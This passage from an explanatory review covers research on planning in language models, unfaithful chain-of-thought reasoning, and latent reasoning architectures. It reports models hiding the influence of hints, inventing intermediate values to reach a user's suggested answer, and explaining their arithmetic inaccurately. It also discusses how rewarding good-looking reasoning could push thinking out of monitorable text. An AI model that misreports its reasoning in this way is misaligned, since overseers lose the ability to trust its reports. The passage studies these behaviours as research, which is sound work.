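Maar and colleagues therefore also tested the words in between. They removed the last word of the second line and asked the model to complete it without seeing the first line. If the model had chosen the earlier words to lead to a rhyme in "-ick", words with that ending should come up unusually often. This happened in every model, and when the researchers had steered the line towards a new rhyme, the new rhyme came up about as often as the original did in unsteered lines. Since the model couldn't see the first line, the remaining words of the second line must have made the rhyme more likely. In one example, the ending of "And stood for years, enduring every trick" changed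 to "sun and rain", so the plan in that case could have been only a few words long.

Changing what the model stores at the line break is a better test of a longer plan, because a line break has no sound and any rhyme stored there must have come from earlier words. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the rhyme information into the second line. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affected the choice of words only near the second line's end.

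In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from the internal vectors of three families of open models. The probes did better at the line break than at the first words after it, and the gap grew with model size. Ma and Rui also replaced the vectors to test whether the models relied on them, and only Gemma 3 27B did. The probes could also read the rhyme at the line break in the other models, but those models evidently got it from somewhere else when they produced it.

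*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the most thorough negative result, on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin added a feature for a word such as "around" at the line break, Gemma 2 2B started the next line with that word in 703 of 720 attempts. The rhyme did not change, as in "Around the beach he soon found out".

That method might have missed the features that represent a plan. Jacopin had to search for features by the words they make the model more likely to output, and such features may act only on the next token. A second experiment avoided this problem by not using features. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which had a different rhyme in each poem. Jacopin then replaced the vectors at the line break in one poem with those from the other, at every layer, and had the model write the fourth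 line.

Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the other rhyme, compared with 4 when Jacopin changed nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment could have detected an effect as small as 1.4%. The two sets of vectors were not identical, so the line break did contain some information about the previous word, but the model barely used it for the rhyme. Jacopin tried this only on Gemma 2 2B, because the small Llama model rhymed too rarely. The experiment doesn't show whether the model plans from the last word itself, which Jacopin didn't alter.

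Hanna and Ameisen may have found what smaller models do instead. They traced the features behind successful rhymes when Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters complete couplets. The model starts the second line with little information about how it will end. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then make the model attend to the end of the first line and copy the sound it has to match. That sound influences the remaining words until the model writes one that rhymes.

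Changing the sound at the end of the first line made the larger Qwen3 models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test whether the words leading up to the rhyme had prepared for it, Hanna and Ameisen took lines the models had written with and without the change, removed the last word, and steered the models towards the new rhyme. The steering worked about equally often on both sets of lines, so the words written after the change hadn't made the new rhyme any easier to produce.

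This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues, who found that the words in between did favour the rhyme, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word, and that steering may have been enough to produce the rhyme after almost any line. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so their test could detect weaker preparation.

### Planning one word ahead

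The evidence for planning in open models is stronger over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models 458 descriptions like the one of the accountant and checked whether they wrote "a" or "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", which is more common in English. Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it.

In these cases, the model had features for the noun before it wrote the article. Removing those features made it write "an" less often. Boosting them to five times their normal strength made models with 4 and 8 billion parameters write "an" in many cases where they had previously failed to. The same changes made almost no difference when the right answer was "a", presumably because a model can write the more common article without a plan.

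Another of the paper's tests is less open to the objection that the model treats a phrase such as "an accountant" as a single unit, like one long word. A model completes sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and has to choose "is" or "are" before it writes the number. The larger models chose the right verb, and features for the number again helped them do it. Smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

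Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to plan one word ahead when it writes text in lines of fixed width. Anthropic researchers traced a case in which features representing the space left on the line combined with features representing the next word and led the model to start a new line.

Hanna and Ameisen also found a few plans that covered a phrase. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features while a model was writing ordinary stories, it sometimes produced the whole phrase needed to include the word. Larger models did this more often, but only a small minority of couplets had these features.

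Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning develops late because ordinary training penalizes a model little for not planning. As in Oesterheld's toy model, each prediction starts from the real text, so a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is still given "an" when it predicts the next word. A model trained on its own writing has to continue from its mistakes, so this kind of training may encourage planning more. Consistent with this, Maar and colleagues found that models further trained to follow instructions generally scored higher on their measures of planning than the base versions.

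### Whole answers and alternatives

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for plans that cover an entire answer. They trained probes on a model's vectors for the prompt, before it had written anything, and found that the probes could predict features of the whole answer, such as its length. They call this response planning. But predicting the length doesn't show that the model is aiming for it, because a probe could make that prediction from the kind of text the prompt requests, such as a haiku or an essay.

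Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure how far ahead models look without training a probe for each kind of information. They compressed groups of a model's vectors into a small set of codes, then calculated the mutual information between the codes for the text so far and those for later tokens:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

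Here $p(a,b)$ is how often codes $a$ and $b$ occur together, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are how often each occurs overall. The result is zero if knowing one code does not help in guessing the other. It is one bit if there are two equally common codes and they always match.

The models' vectors contained information about tokens well beyond the next one when the task required looking far ahead, but mostly about the next token when only local grammar mattered. Training models to predict several tokens at once slightly increased the information their vectors contained about later tokens.

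Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also looked at tasks with more than one correct answer, and found that the vectors kept information about correct answers the model didn't give. This fits the rabbit poem, where "habit" was also available. The finding doesn't show that the model compared the options and picked one, as someone choosing a chess move might. They use these measures only to compare cases within a task, not as a direct measure of planning. Two sets of vectors can also share information just because both depend on the same earlier text.

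The table grades these results by the strongest of the three tests they pass.

| Study | Task | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Steers the words in between, in the poems they traced |
| Hanna and Ameisen | "A" or "an", "is" or "are" in Qwen3 | Steers the word before; reliable only in larger models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Couplets in Qwen3 | Changes the rhyme in larger models; steers a short phrase in a few cases |
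| Maar and colleagues | Rhymes in 23 open models | Steers the words in between, perhaps only the last few |
| Ma and Rui | Rhymes at the line break | Changes the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B; only readable in the others |
| Jacopin | Rhymes at the line break in Gemma 2 2B | Some information about the rhyme, which the model barely uses |
| Rofin and colleagues | Later tokens in Gemma 2 2B | Readable, mostly without pre-caching |
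| Dong and colleagues | Features of a whole answer | Readable |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Grammar, path-finding and ordinary text | Shared information with later tokens |

The longest planning range measured in models is similar to that of human speakers. Claude had candidates for a word seven places ahead, and people's slips show that they sometimes have a word ready several places early. People usually also have the gist of a sentence before they start, but the experiments on models would mostly miss a gist because they test for a particular word or sound. The range depends on the task for both people and models. The students who did sums aloud planned the whole answer when they had time, but began speaking before they had it when they were rushed. Looking ahead helps a model more in a couplet than in most prose. The open models in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters,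 and planning generally increased with size, so the largest current models may well plan further ahead.

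## Whether written reasoning is the thinking or an account of it

Many current models write hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. On easy questions, this text is often not the whole of the model's thinking, though people who think that nothing else lasts from token to token tend to regard it that way. A model can have its answer to an easy question before it writes any reasoning, and it will usually give the same answer if someone deletes the reasoning. On hard questions, the model needs the text, but the text can still leave out what led the model to its answer.

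Written reasoning can be part of the thinking or an explanation of it. Someone who multiplies 347 by 86 on paper writes down partial results because they can't keep them all in mind, and one wrong digit will make the answer wrong. But a person explaining why they bought a flat may mention the light even though they chose it for the price, and crossing out that remark wouldn't change the decision.

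If written reasoning were all of a model's thinking, changing the text would change the answer, and whatever drove the answer would appear in the text. Researchers have tested both predictions.

### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model with 175 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from eight collections. The model wrote about four sentences of reasoning for each question, and the researchers then altered that reasoning. In one question, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from the altered figure, got 6%, and chose the option "4.67%", although the question still contained the correct figure.

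They also cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer. On algebra word problems, the model's answers with full reasoning and with no reasoning differed more than 60% of the time. On three collections of school science questions, they differed less than 10% of the time. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning.

If an answer survives this treatment, the test shows only that the model could reach it without the written reasoning. That reasoning may still have contributed to the answer when the model first wrote it. Because the question is still there, the model may get to the same answer another way, as a person who loses their notes on an easy sum can redo it in their head.

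Written reasoning can also affect a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised the model's accuracy only from 42% to 43%. Yet cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it changed the answers more often than in any other set of questions except the algebra problems.

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the model was using its written reasoning in a way that a reader couldn't see. Replacing the reasoning with dots was no better than having no reasoning, so the extra forward passes alone didn't help. When another model reworded the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit didn't depend on a code hidden in the exact wording.

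The results also depended on model size. In seven of the eight collections, writing out reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, models were more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning when they were larger or when the sums were easier.

### What the reasoning leaves out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what drove its answer. Before each question, they put worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). This made models more likely to choose (A), but their reasoning contained other reasons for the choice and left out the pattern.

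Yanda Chen and colleagues applied a similar test in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. They added a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. If a model chose that option only with the hint, the hint probably made the difference. In those cases, the model's written reasoning often did not acknowledge the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports results from this kind of test on open models from several developers. Some models acknowledged the hint much more often in their reasoning than in their answers to the user. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its reasoning but in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. Anyone who read only the answers would think these models had ignored the hints.

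The rates also depend on which judge classifies the reasoning. One automated judge in the study classified 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a second judge classified 82.6% as faithful. They disagreed most about hints that gave the user's own opinion, perhaps because the reasoning can mention that opinion without stating that it influenced the answer.

A hint can also influence a model's written reasoning without being mentioned in it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a model that, given a hint, treated an "electrical path" as a physical path that nothing must block. In another case, the model skipped options such as glaciers and grasslands, which it had considered when there was no hint. A reader could follow such reasoning to the hinted answer but wouldn't learn why the model read the question so oddly. The text may well have helped the model compute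 the answer, but it doesn't fully explain how the model reached it.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers inserted false reasons into a model's reasoning. One inserted passage was an instruction to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. In another, the reason was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The passages changed the models' answers, but the models did not acknowledge their influence.

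### Answers that come before the reasoning

If a model already has its answer when it starts to reason, researchers should be able to find the answer in its vectors. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for it in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They asked questions with two possible answers and recorded the residual stream at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the model began its reasoning. They then took the average vector for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for "no":

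$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The closer a new question's vector points to the direction of $w$, the more likely the model should be to answer "yes". The measure of the probe's performance is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

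| Task | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the most. This suggests that the model worked out many of those answers while writing.

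Cox and colleagues also added a multiple of $w$ to the residual stream, or subtracted it, while a model was writing. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than equally large changes in random directions. Some models made up facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. But the researchers applied the change at every token, so it may have produced the false facts directly, without any stored answer.

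The paper's word for these answers, "pre-committed", is also a little strong. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer usually stayed the same, as one would expect if the model already had it. But when they used misleading reasoning instead, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, the questions on which the probes were almost perfect. So even when a model's vectors already contain an answer, the written reasoning can still change it.

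Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped the reasoning at various points and tried to find the model's eventual answer in three ways. They used a probe to read the model's vectors, prompted the model to answer immediately, and had a separate model judge whether the text indicated an answer yet.

On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the on-the-spot answers were accurate from the start, but the model that read the text could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

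Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy changed during the reasoning. A difference near zero means that the vectors and the text revealed the answer at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the hard questions its text revealed the answer somewhat later than its vectors did. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

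They call the early kind of reasoning "performative", because the model writes as if it were still undecided. The model may have learned in training to write out reasoning for every question, and need not be trying to mislead anyone. Some of the apparent hesitation reflects real uncertainty, since models backtracked or announced a sudden realization almost only in responses where the probe's estimate shifted a lot. It was less clear whether the hesitation and the shift happened at the same moment.

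The probe worked only when it combined vectors from many tokens. With a single token, it did little better than chance. The answer therefore seems to be stored across earlier columns, where later columns can use it, rather than held in every new column the way a person keeps a tune in mind. The on-the-spot answers are weaker evidence of a persistent thought because, as in the number-guessing games, the model may not have computed an answer until someone asked.

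Researchers can also mistake a probe's detection of the next word for evidence of a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and probed them just before their reasoning named a wrong one. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. A probe trained to find the final answer at the same positions was right 22.1% of the time, close to its chance rate of 18.6%. The final answer became easy to decode only in the last few tokens before the model stated it. Accuracy rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer to 85.7% one token before.

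On MMLU questions, Han and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3-8B, where a probe decoded the final answer much more accurately than the next candidate. This would make sense if the model could answer many MMLU questions without written reasoning but needed it for the puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B solved the puzzles at chance level without reasoning and about half the time with it. But the MMLU test used a different model, a different kind of probe and different questions, so Han and colleagues could not tell which change mattered.

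### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model can also explain an answer after giving it. The Anthropic researchers who traced the rabbit poem asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and it said 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Instead, some of the features behind the answer estimated the size of the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and got around 92. Others handled only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

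The model's explanation was partly right. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no sign that it carried the 1. They suggest that a model learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusts the weights until the model gets sums right, by whatever method works. The model learns to explain by imitating people, who usually describe what they learned at school.

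This came after the model's answer, so it was not a chain of thought. The same researchers also found a chain of thought that a model had worked out backwards from the user's answer. The model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it couldn't calculate the cosine. The user mentioned having got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally, wrote down 0.8 as the cosine, and then multiplied by 5 to reach 4. When the researchers changed the user's number, the reasoning led to the new number.

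In another problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64. This time it did work out the square root of 64, and got the same result whatever answer the user suggested. A correctly calculated 0.8 and an invented one look the same in writing, so researchers had to examine the model's features to tell them apart.

### People's reasons

People also give reasons that had little to do with what they did. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

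In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later named examples of categories such as detergents. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide. Across eight such pairs, learning the related pair doubled the average rate of naming the target word from 10% to 20%. The students could still remember the pairs, but when asked about their answers they said things like "My mother uses Tide".

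Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for them to hold one and reach the other. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging as he walked past. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when he pressed them. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea had come with an image of monkeys swinging from trees.

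Maier had also shown some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. They all said the twirling weight had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would, rather than by looking back at the process that produced it. Their explanations are often right because plausible causes are often the real ones. Claude seems to have done something similar when it explained its addition.

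The studies don't measure how often people are wrong in ordinary life, since Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected mistakes. Philosophers also disagree about what the mistakes show. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stockings study as evidence against introspection are wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about. For instance, a shopper may be right that she thought the last pair was the softest, but not know that its position made her think so.

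The stockings study also can't show which individual shoppers were influenced by position, because some would have chosen the pair on the right anyway. Researchers testing a model can ask the same question again without the hint, but they can't have a shopper choose again with no memory of the first time.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when individuals give false reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of each person's 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

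People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including swaps they later said they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. The reasons they gave for choices they hadn't made were as detailed and confident as the reasons for their real choices. Some mentioned a feature that only the face they hadn't chosen had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, so a trace of the real choice remained.

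Some of these people may have noticed more than they said. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version of the experiment and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not people said anything, and people often said afterwards that they had noticed swaps they hadn't mentioned. This is good evidence that earlier studies exaggerated how often people miss the swaps. Grassi and colleagues call it conclusive evidence of hidden detection, but a pupil could respond to a mismatch that the person never consciously noticed, and in the first of their two experiments only 11 people had any swaps that they failed to identify even afterwards.

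Someone who notices a swap and politely invents a reason differs from someone who sincerely believes the reason, and tests on models also have to tell such cases apart. GPT-OSS's answers never acknowledged the hints, but its reasoning shows that it had taken them into account, so leaving them out of its answers did not mean that it had no access to them.

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, so the reasons couldn't have affected the choice. A chain of thought comes before the answer and is part of the model's input while it produces the answer. So the human studies are a good comparison for Claude's account of how it adds numbers, but a poorer one for a chain of thought. Working on paper is closer to a chain of thought, because a person who writes down a partial result then uses it.

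### Hard questions need the text

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between models that reason in writing because they have to and models that only tend to. A model has to write when a problem needs more steps in a row than its layers allow. In a 2025 paper, Scott Emmons and colleagues similarly distinguish chain of thought as computation from chain of thought as rationalization. If they are right, tests on easy questions can greatly underestimate how much a model depends on its written reasoning when a problem is hard.

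This argument shows only that some of the tokens must carry intermediate results. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps that can't be combined, and a model can do 40 of them in one forward pass. It then needs at least 25 passes, and has to carry intermediate results through at least 24 tokens (more if a result doesn't fit into one token). Its reasoning may be thousands of tokens long, and the rest need not be useful or true for the argument to hold. Korbak and colleagues also point out that a model could in principle give words private meanings that people can't follow. They don't think current models do this, because models learn from human writing to use words much as people do.

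*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) suggests that written reasoning can be part of a transformer's thinking. When a model had learned to answer without written reasoning, a probe couldn't recover the answer from the early layers, did better in the middle layers and did best near the top. When a model had its written reasoning in the context, the probe could recover the answer from every layer. Much of the problem was evidently solved before the final pass began, although the result would be less impressive if the reasoning had already stated the answer.

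The findings on easy and hard questions are consistent if a model does as much as it can in its vectors and needs the text for the rest. When it can answer a question in a single pass, the answer is in its vectors before the written reasoning begins, and deleting that reasoning makes little difference. On harder questions, the vectors contain no answer for a probe to find until the model has written down some intermediate results. Both can happen in one response, for example if a model recalls a formula without writing it down but has to write out the calculation.

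Which questions are easy depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, Boppana and colleagues could read the full-size DeepSeek-R1's answer almost from the start of its reasoning, but could read the answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter version only in the second half. This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' 2023 findings. As models can do more in a single pass, they will need written reasoning for fewer questions, and more of what they write may be an account of an answer they already have.

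Training does little to make that account accurate. Korbak and colleagues explain that developers usually reward reasoning models for correct final answers and don't directly reward the reasoning, so the text only has to help the model reach the answer. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could make the account less accurate, because the model might learn to write what its developers like to read and do more of its actual reasoning outside the text. It would be least able to do this on the hardest problems, which it can't solve without writing something down.

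## What changes when a model reasons in vectors instead of words

An ordinary transformer can't return a late-layer result to its early layers without writing it out as text. Adding a direct link between them helps small models, which then predict text about as well as ordinary models with twice as many layers. The experiments don't yet show that the link lets a model follow a long series of changes. Above about a billion parameters, models that reason in vectors still do worse than models that reason in writing.

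Latent reasoning is intermediate reasoning done in a model's internal vectors instead of in written text. *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), gives several reasons to want it. Most tokens in a written chain of thought keep the sentences grammatical and the topic clear but do little to advance the reasoning. Each one still requires a full forward pass. Reducing an internal vector to a single word can also lose information.

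### Extra tokens with nothing in them

The simplest way to let a model think more without words is to put meaningless tokens, called filler tokens, before its answer, such as a row of dots. Each one adds a column to the grid, and the layers in that column can do part of the computation and store the result in the key-value cache. The dots are the same for every question, so they can't carry any of the reasoning themselves.

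Filler tokens add columns without adding layers, so they can help with work that splits into many small pieces, but not with a long chain in which each step depends on the one before.

In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained a small transformer to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero. A list of 12 items contains 220 trios, which is a lot to check in one column but easy to divide among many columns. The model got nearly every list right with dots before the answer, and did much worse without them. It learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions that split the problem into independent checks. It didn't learn to use them from solutions in the usual step-by-step style.

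In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that large models did no better when given filler dots before answering. More recent models do benefit from filler. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave models fairly easy competition mathematics problems and made them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when filler, such as counting "1 2 3", came before the answer.

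Repeating the problem several times also raised the score to 51%, and across models it worked more reliably than filler. This is probably because every column in the second copy can attend to all of the first, including the end of the problem.

Six points is a small gain, but it is good evidence of persistent thought in a commercial model, because nobody had tampered with the vectors. The model computed something in columns whose text was useless, and this improved a later answer. Greenblatt also found that scores rose smoothly as he added more filler, although very long filler often did harm. The smooth rise would be hard to explain if the filler had helped by changing the style of the prompt instead.

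Models are also getting better at unwritten reasoning in general. In another post, Greenblatt estimated how long a person would need for problems that a model can solve half the time without writing out any reasoning. For Opus 4.5 this was about three and a half minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every nine months. He used Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long a typical competition entrant would take, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figure. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing as pretraining makes them better at predicting text.

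In an ordinary transformer, the vectors in each column have to both predict the next word and store information for later columns, the same conflict as in Oesterheld's toy model. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a more elaborate design, which separates these roles by adding a special token after every word to make the prediction. Later columns can read these prediction tokens only within a short window, so information needed for longer has to be stored in the word columns.

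### Feeding the last vector back in

Every dot enters the network as the same vector from the lookup table, so a row of dots can't lengthen a chain of reasoning. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Shibo Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that overcomes this limit, called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought".

While a Coconut model is reasoning, its final vector goes into the bottom of the next column, in place of a token's vector from the lookup table. The software doesn't pick a word, so the next column also receives any information that a single word would leave out. After a fixed number of these continuous thoughts, the model goes back to writing words.

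Each continuous thought starts from the final result of the previous one and can use all the model's layers again. Six continuous thoughts in a 12-layer model therefore allow a chain of computation more than 70 layers long.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way in stages. They started with problems that came with written solutions, replaced the first written step with continuous thoughts, and trained the model again. They then did the same with each following step until no written steps were left. They tested the model on school mathematics problems and on logic puzzles. Each puzzle contains interconnected made-up facts, such as "every grimpus is a yimpus", and the model has to find a path through them.

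| What GPT-2 did before answering | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with ordinary training | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Nothing, with training in stages | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Blank tokens, with training in stages | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Continuous thoughts, with training in stages | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |

Hao and colleagues suggested that a continuous thought can represent several possible next steps at once, which would help in puzzles with many dead ends. But nearly all of the improvement on the puzzles came from the way they trained the model. It did almost as well with blank tokens in place of continuous thoughts, and also with the staged training and no extra tokens.

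On the mathematics problems, feeding the vectors back seems to have helped, since the model scored ten points higher than it did with blank tokens. It scored higher still with written reasoning, but used about three times as many tokens.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that Coconut's latent tokens mostly act as placeholders, and that performance gains may come from shortcuts in the training data. Part of the evidence is that the latent tokens lie far from the vectors for any ordinary word. That is weak evidence on its own, since a useful intermediate result need not resemble a word. The paper's attempts to steer the model by altering these tokens are a better test, and the results also support its conclusion.

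A bigger difficulty is that existing methods for replacing written steps with vectors do worse than written reasoning above 1 billion parameters, and the gap widens with scale, according to *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026). Large models may have more to lose by giving up written steps, because they have been trained on a vast number of worked solutions in words, and nobody can give them examples of good reasoning in vectors.

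Coconut feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input only while the model is reasoning. Once the model starts writing its answer, it passes forward only tokens and cached keys and values, like a standard transformer.

### Running the same layers again

Depth recurrence, or looping, means running the same layers several times on one token before choosing the output. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers convert the input into a form the network can work on, four layers run over and over, and two more produce the prediction. With $r$ rounds, each token passes through

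$$2 + 4r + 2$$

layers. At 32 rounds that is 132 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight.

Geiping and colleagues varied the number of rounds during training so that users could choose the number later. Questions that need little reasoning stopped benefiting after fewer rounds than school mathematics problems did.

Later in 2025, a team led by ByteDance released the Ouro models, which run their whole stack of layers four times. They have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters but match ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. In tests on small models, the team found that looping helped a network combine facts but not store more of them.

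That fits the two-step questions studied by Biran and colleagues, where a model could identify "John Lennon" too late in its layers to look up his marriage. A looped model reuses the layers that store such facts, so it could look up the marriage on a later pass.

But looping doesn't pass an updated state to the next token. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* explains that a looped network is equivalent to a deeper ordinary network that reuses its weights. In the second round on a token, attention reads what earlier columns computed in their second round. So a column can still build on its neighbour's answer only at a later stage than the one that produced it.

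The 80-layer model that follows a ball under cups needs two layers for each swap, so it can follow 40 swaps one by one in a single pass through its layers. Running the layers four times gives it the equivalent of 320 layers, enough for 160 swaps, but it still runs out of layers at the 161st. With step recurrence, the model passes the ball position it has computed into the early layers of the next column, where all 80 layers are available again, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of swaps.

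The way a looped model stores its keys and values can make this distinction less clear. The model computes a new set in every round. Keeping them all takes a lot of memory, so some versions keep only the set from the last round. The first round on the next token then reads results from the last round on the current token. This lets a late result reach an early stage, so a chain of updates could in principle continue from token to token without any text.

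The Ouro team tried keeping only the last round's keys and values while a model was writing, and its mathematics scores hardly changed. This shows that a model can work under this arrangement, but not that it uses the new route for long chains. If its training didn't include that route, it would probably not have learned to use it that way.

### Giving the next token a finished result

The most direct test of step recurrence comes from researchers at Microsoft and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, save a late-layer vector from each token and feed it into the layers of the next. In the simplest version,

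$$h_t = F(E[x_t],\, h_{t-1};\, C_{<t})$$

Here $h_t$ is the final vector for token $t$, $E[x_t]$ is the token's vector from the lookup table, and $C_{<t}$ is the cache of keys and values from earlier tokens. An ordinary transformer uses every input in the equation except $h_{t-1}$. Apart from the cache, Mozer and colleagues use the same equation for the human mind, with $h$ as the state.

The network adds a small multiple of the saved vector to the residual stream at each layer and mixes the vector into the keys and values. It has already computed that vector for the previous token, so generating text takes only 9% longer.

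In a second paper, *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) compared this design with other ways of adding computation. They measured how well each model predicted ordinary text, in bits per byte. A byte is roughly one character, and a lower score means better predictions. The table gives results for their smaller networks, with time per token relative to an ordinary model.

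| Model | Bits per byte | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 16 layers | 0.818 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, 32 layers | 0.798 | 2.0 |
| 16 layers, run twice | 0.804 | 2.0 |
| 16 layers, run three times | 0.799 | 3.0 |
| 16 layers with carry-over | 0.798 | 1.1 |
| 16 layers with carry-over and one thought token | 0.783 | 2.3 |

For a five-character word, an improvement of 0.02 bits per byte means giving the correct word about 7% more probability. Carry-over alone improved the model by this much, as did doubling the number of layers. Carry-over added little time per token, but training the model with it took roughly twice the computation of training the ordinary 16-layer model.

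The last row adds a thought token after each real token. A thought token is an extra pass through the network that doesn't produce a word. This pass could have helped just by adding computation, so Huang and colleagues kept the thought tokens but cut the link that feeds each thought token's result into the next real token. Later columns could still attend to the thought tokens through the cache. The score worsened from 0.783 to 0.792, which is good evidence that the direct link provides something useful that the cache doesn't.

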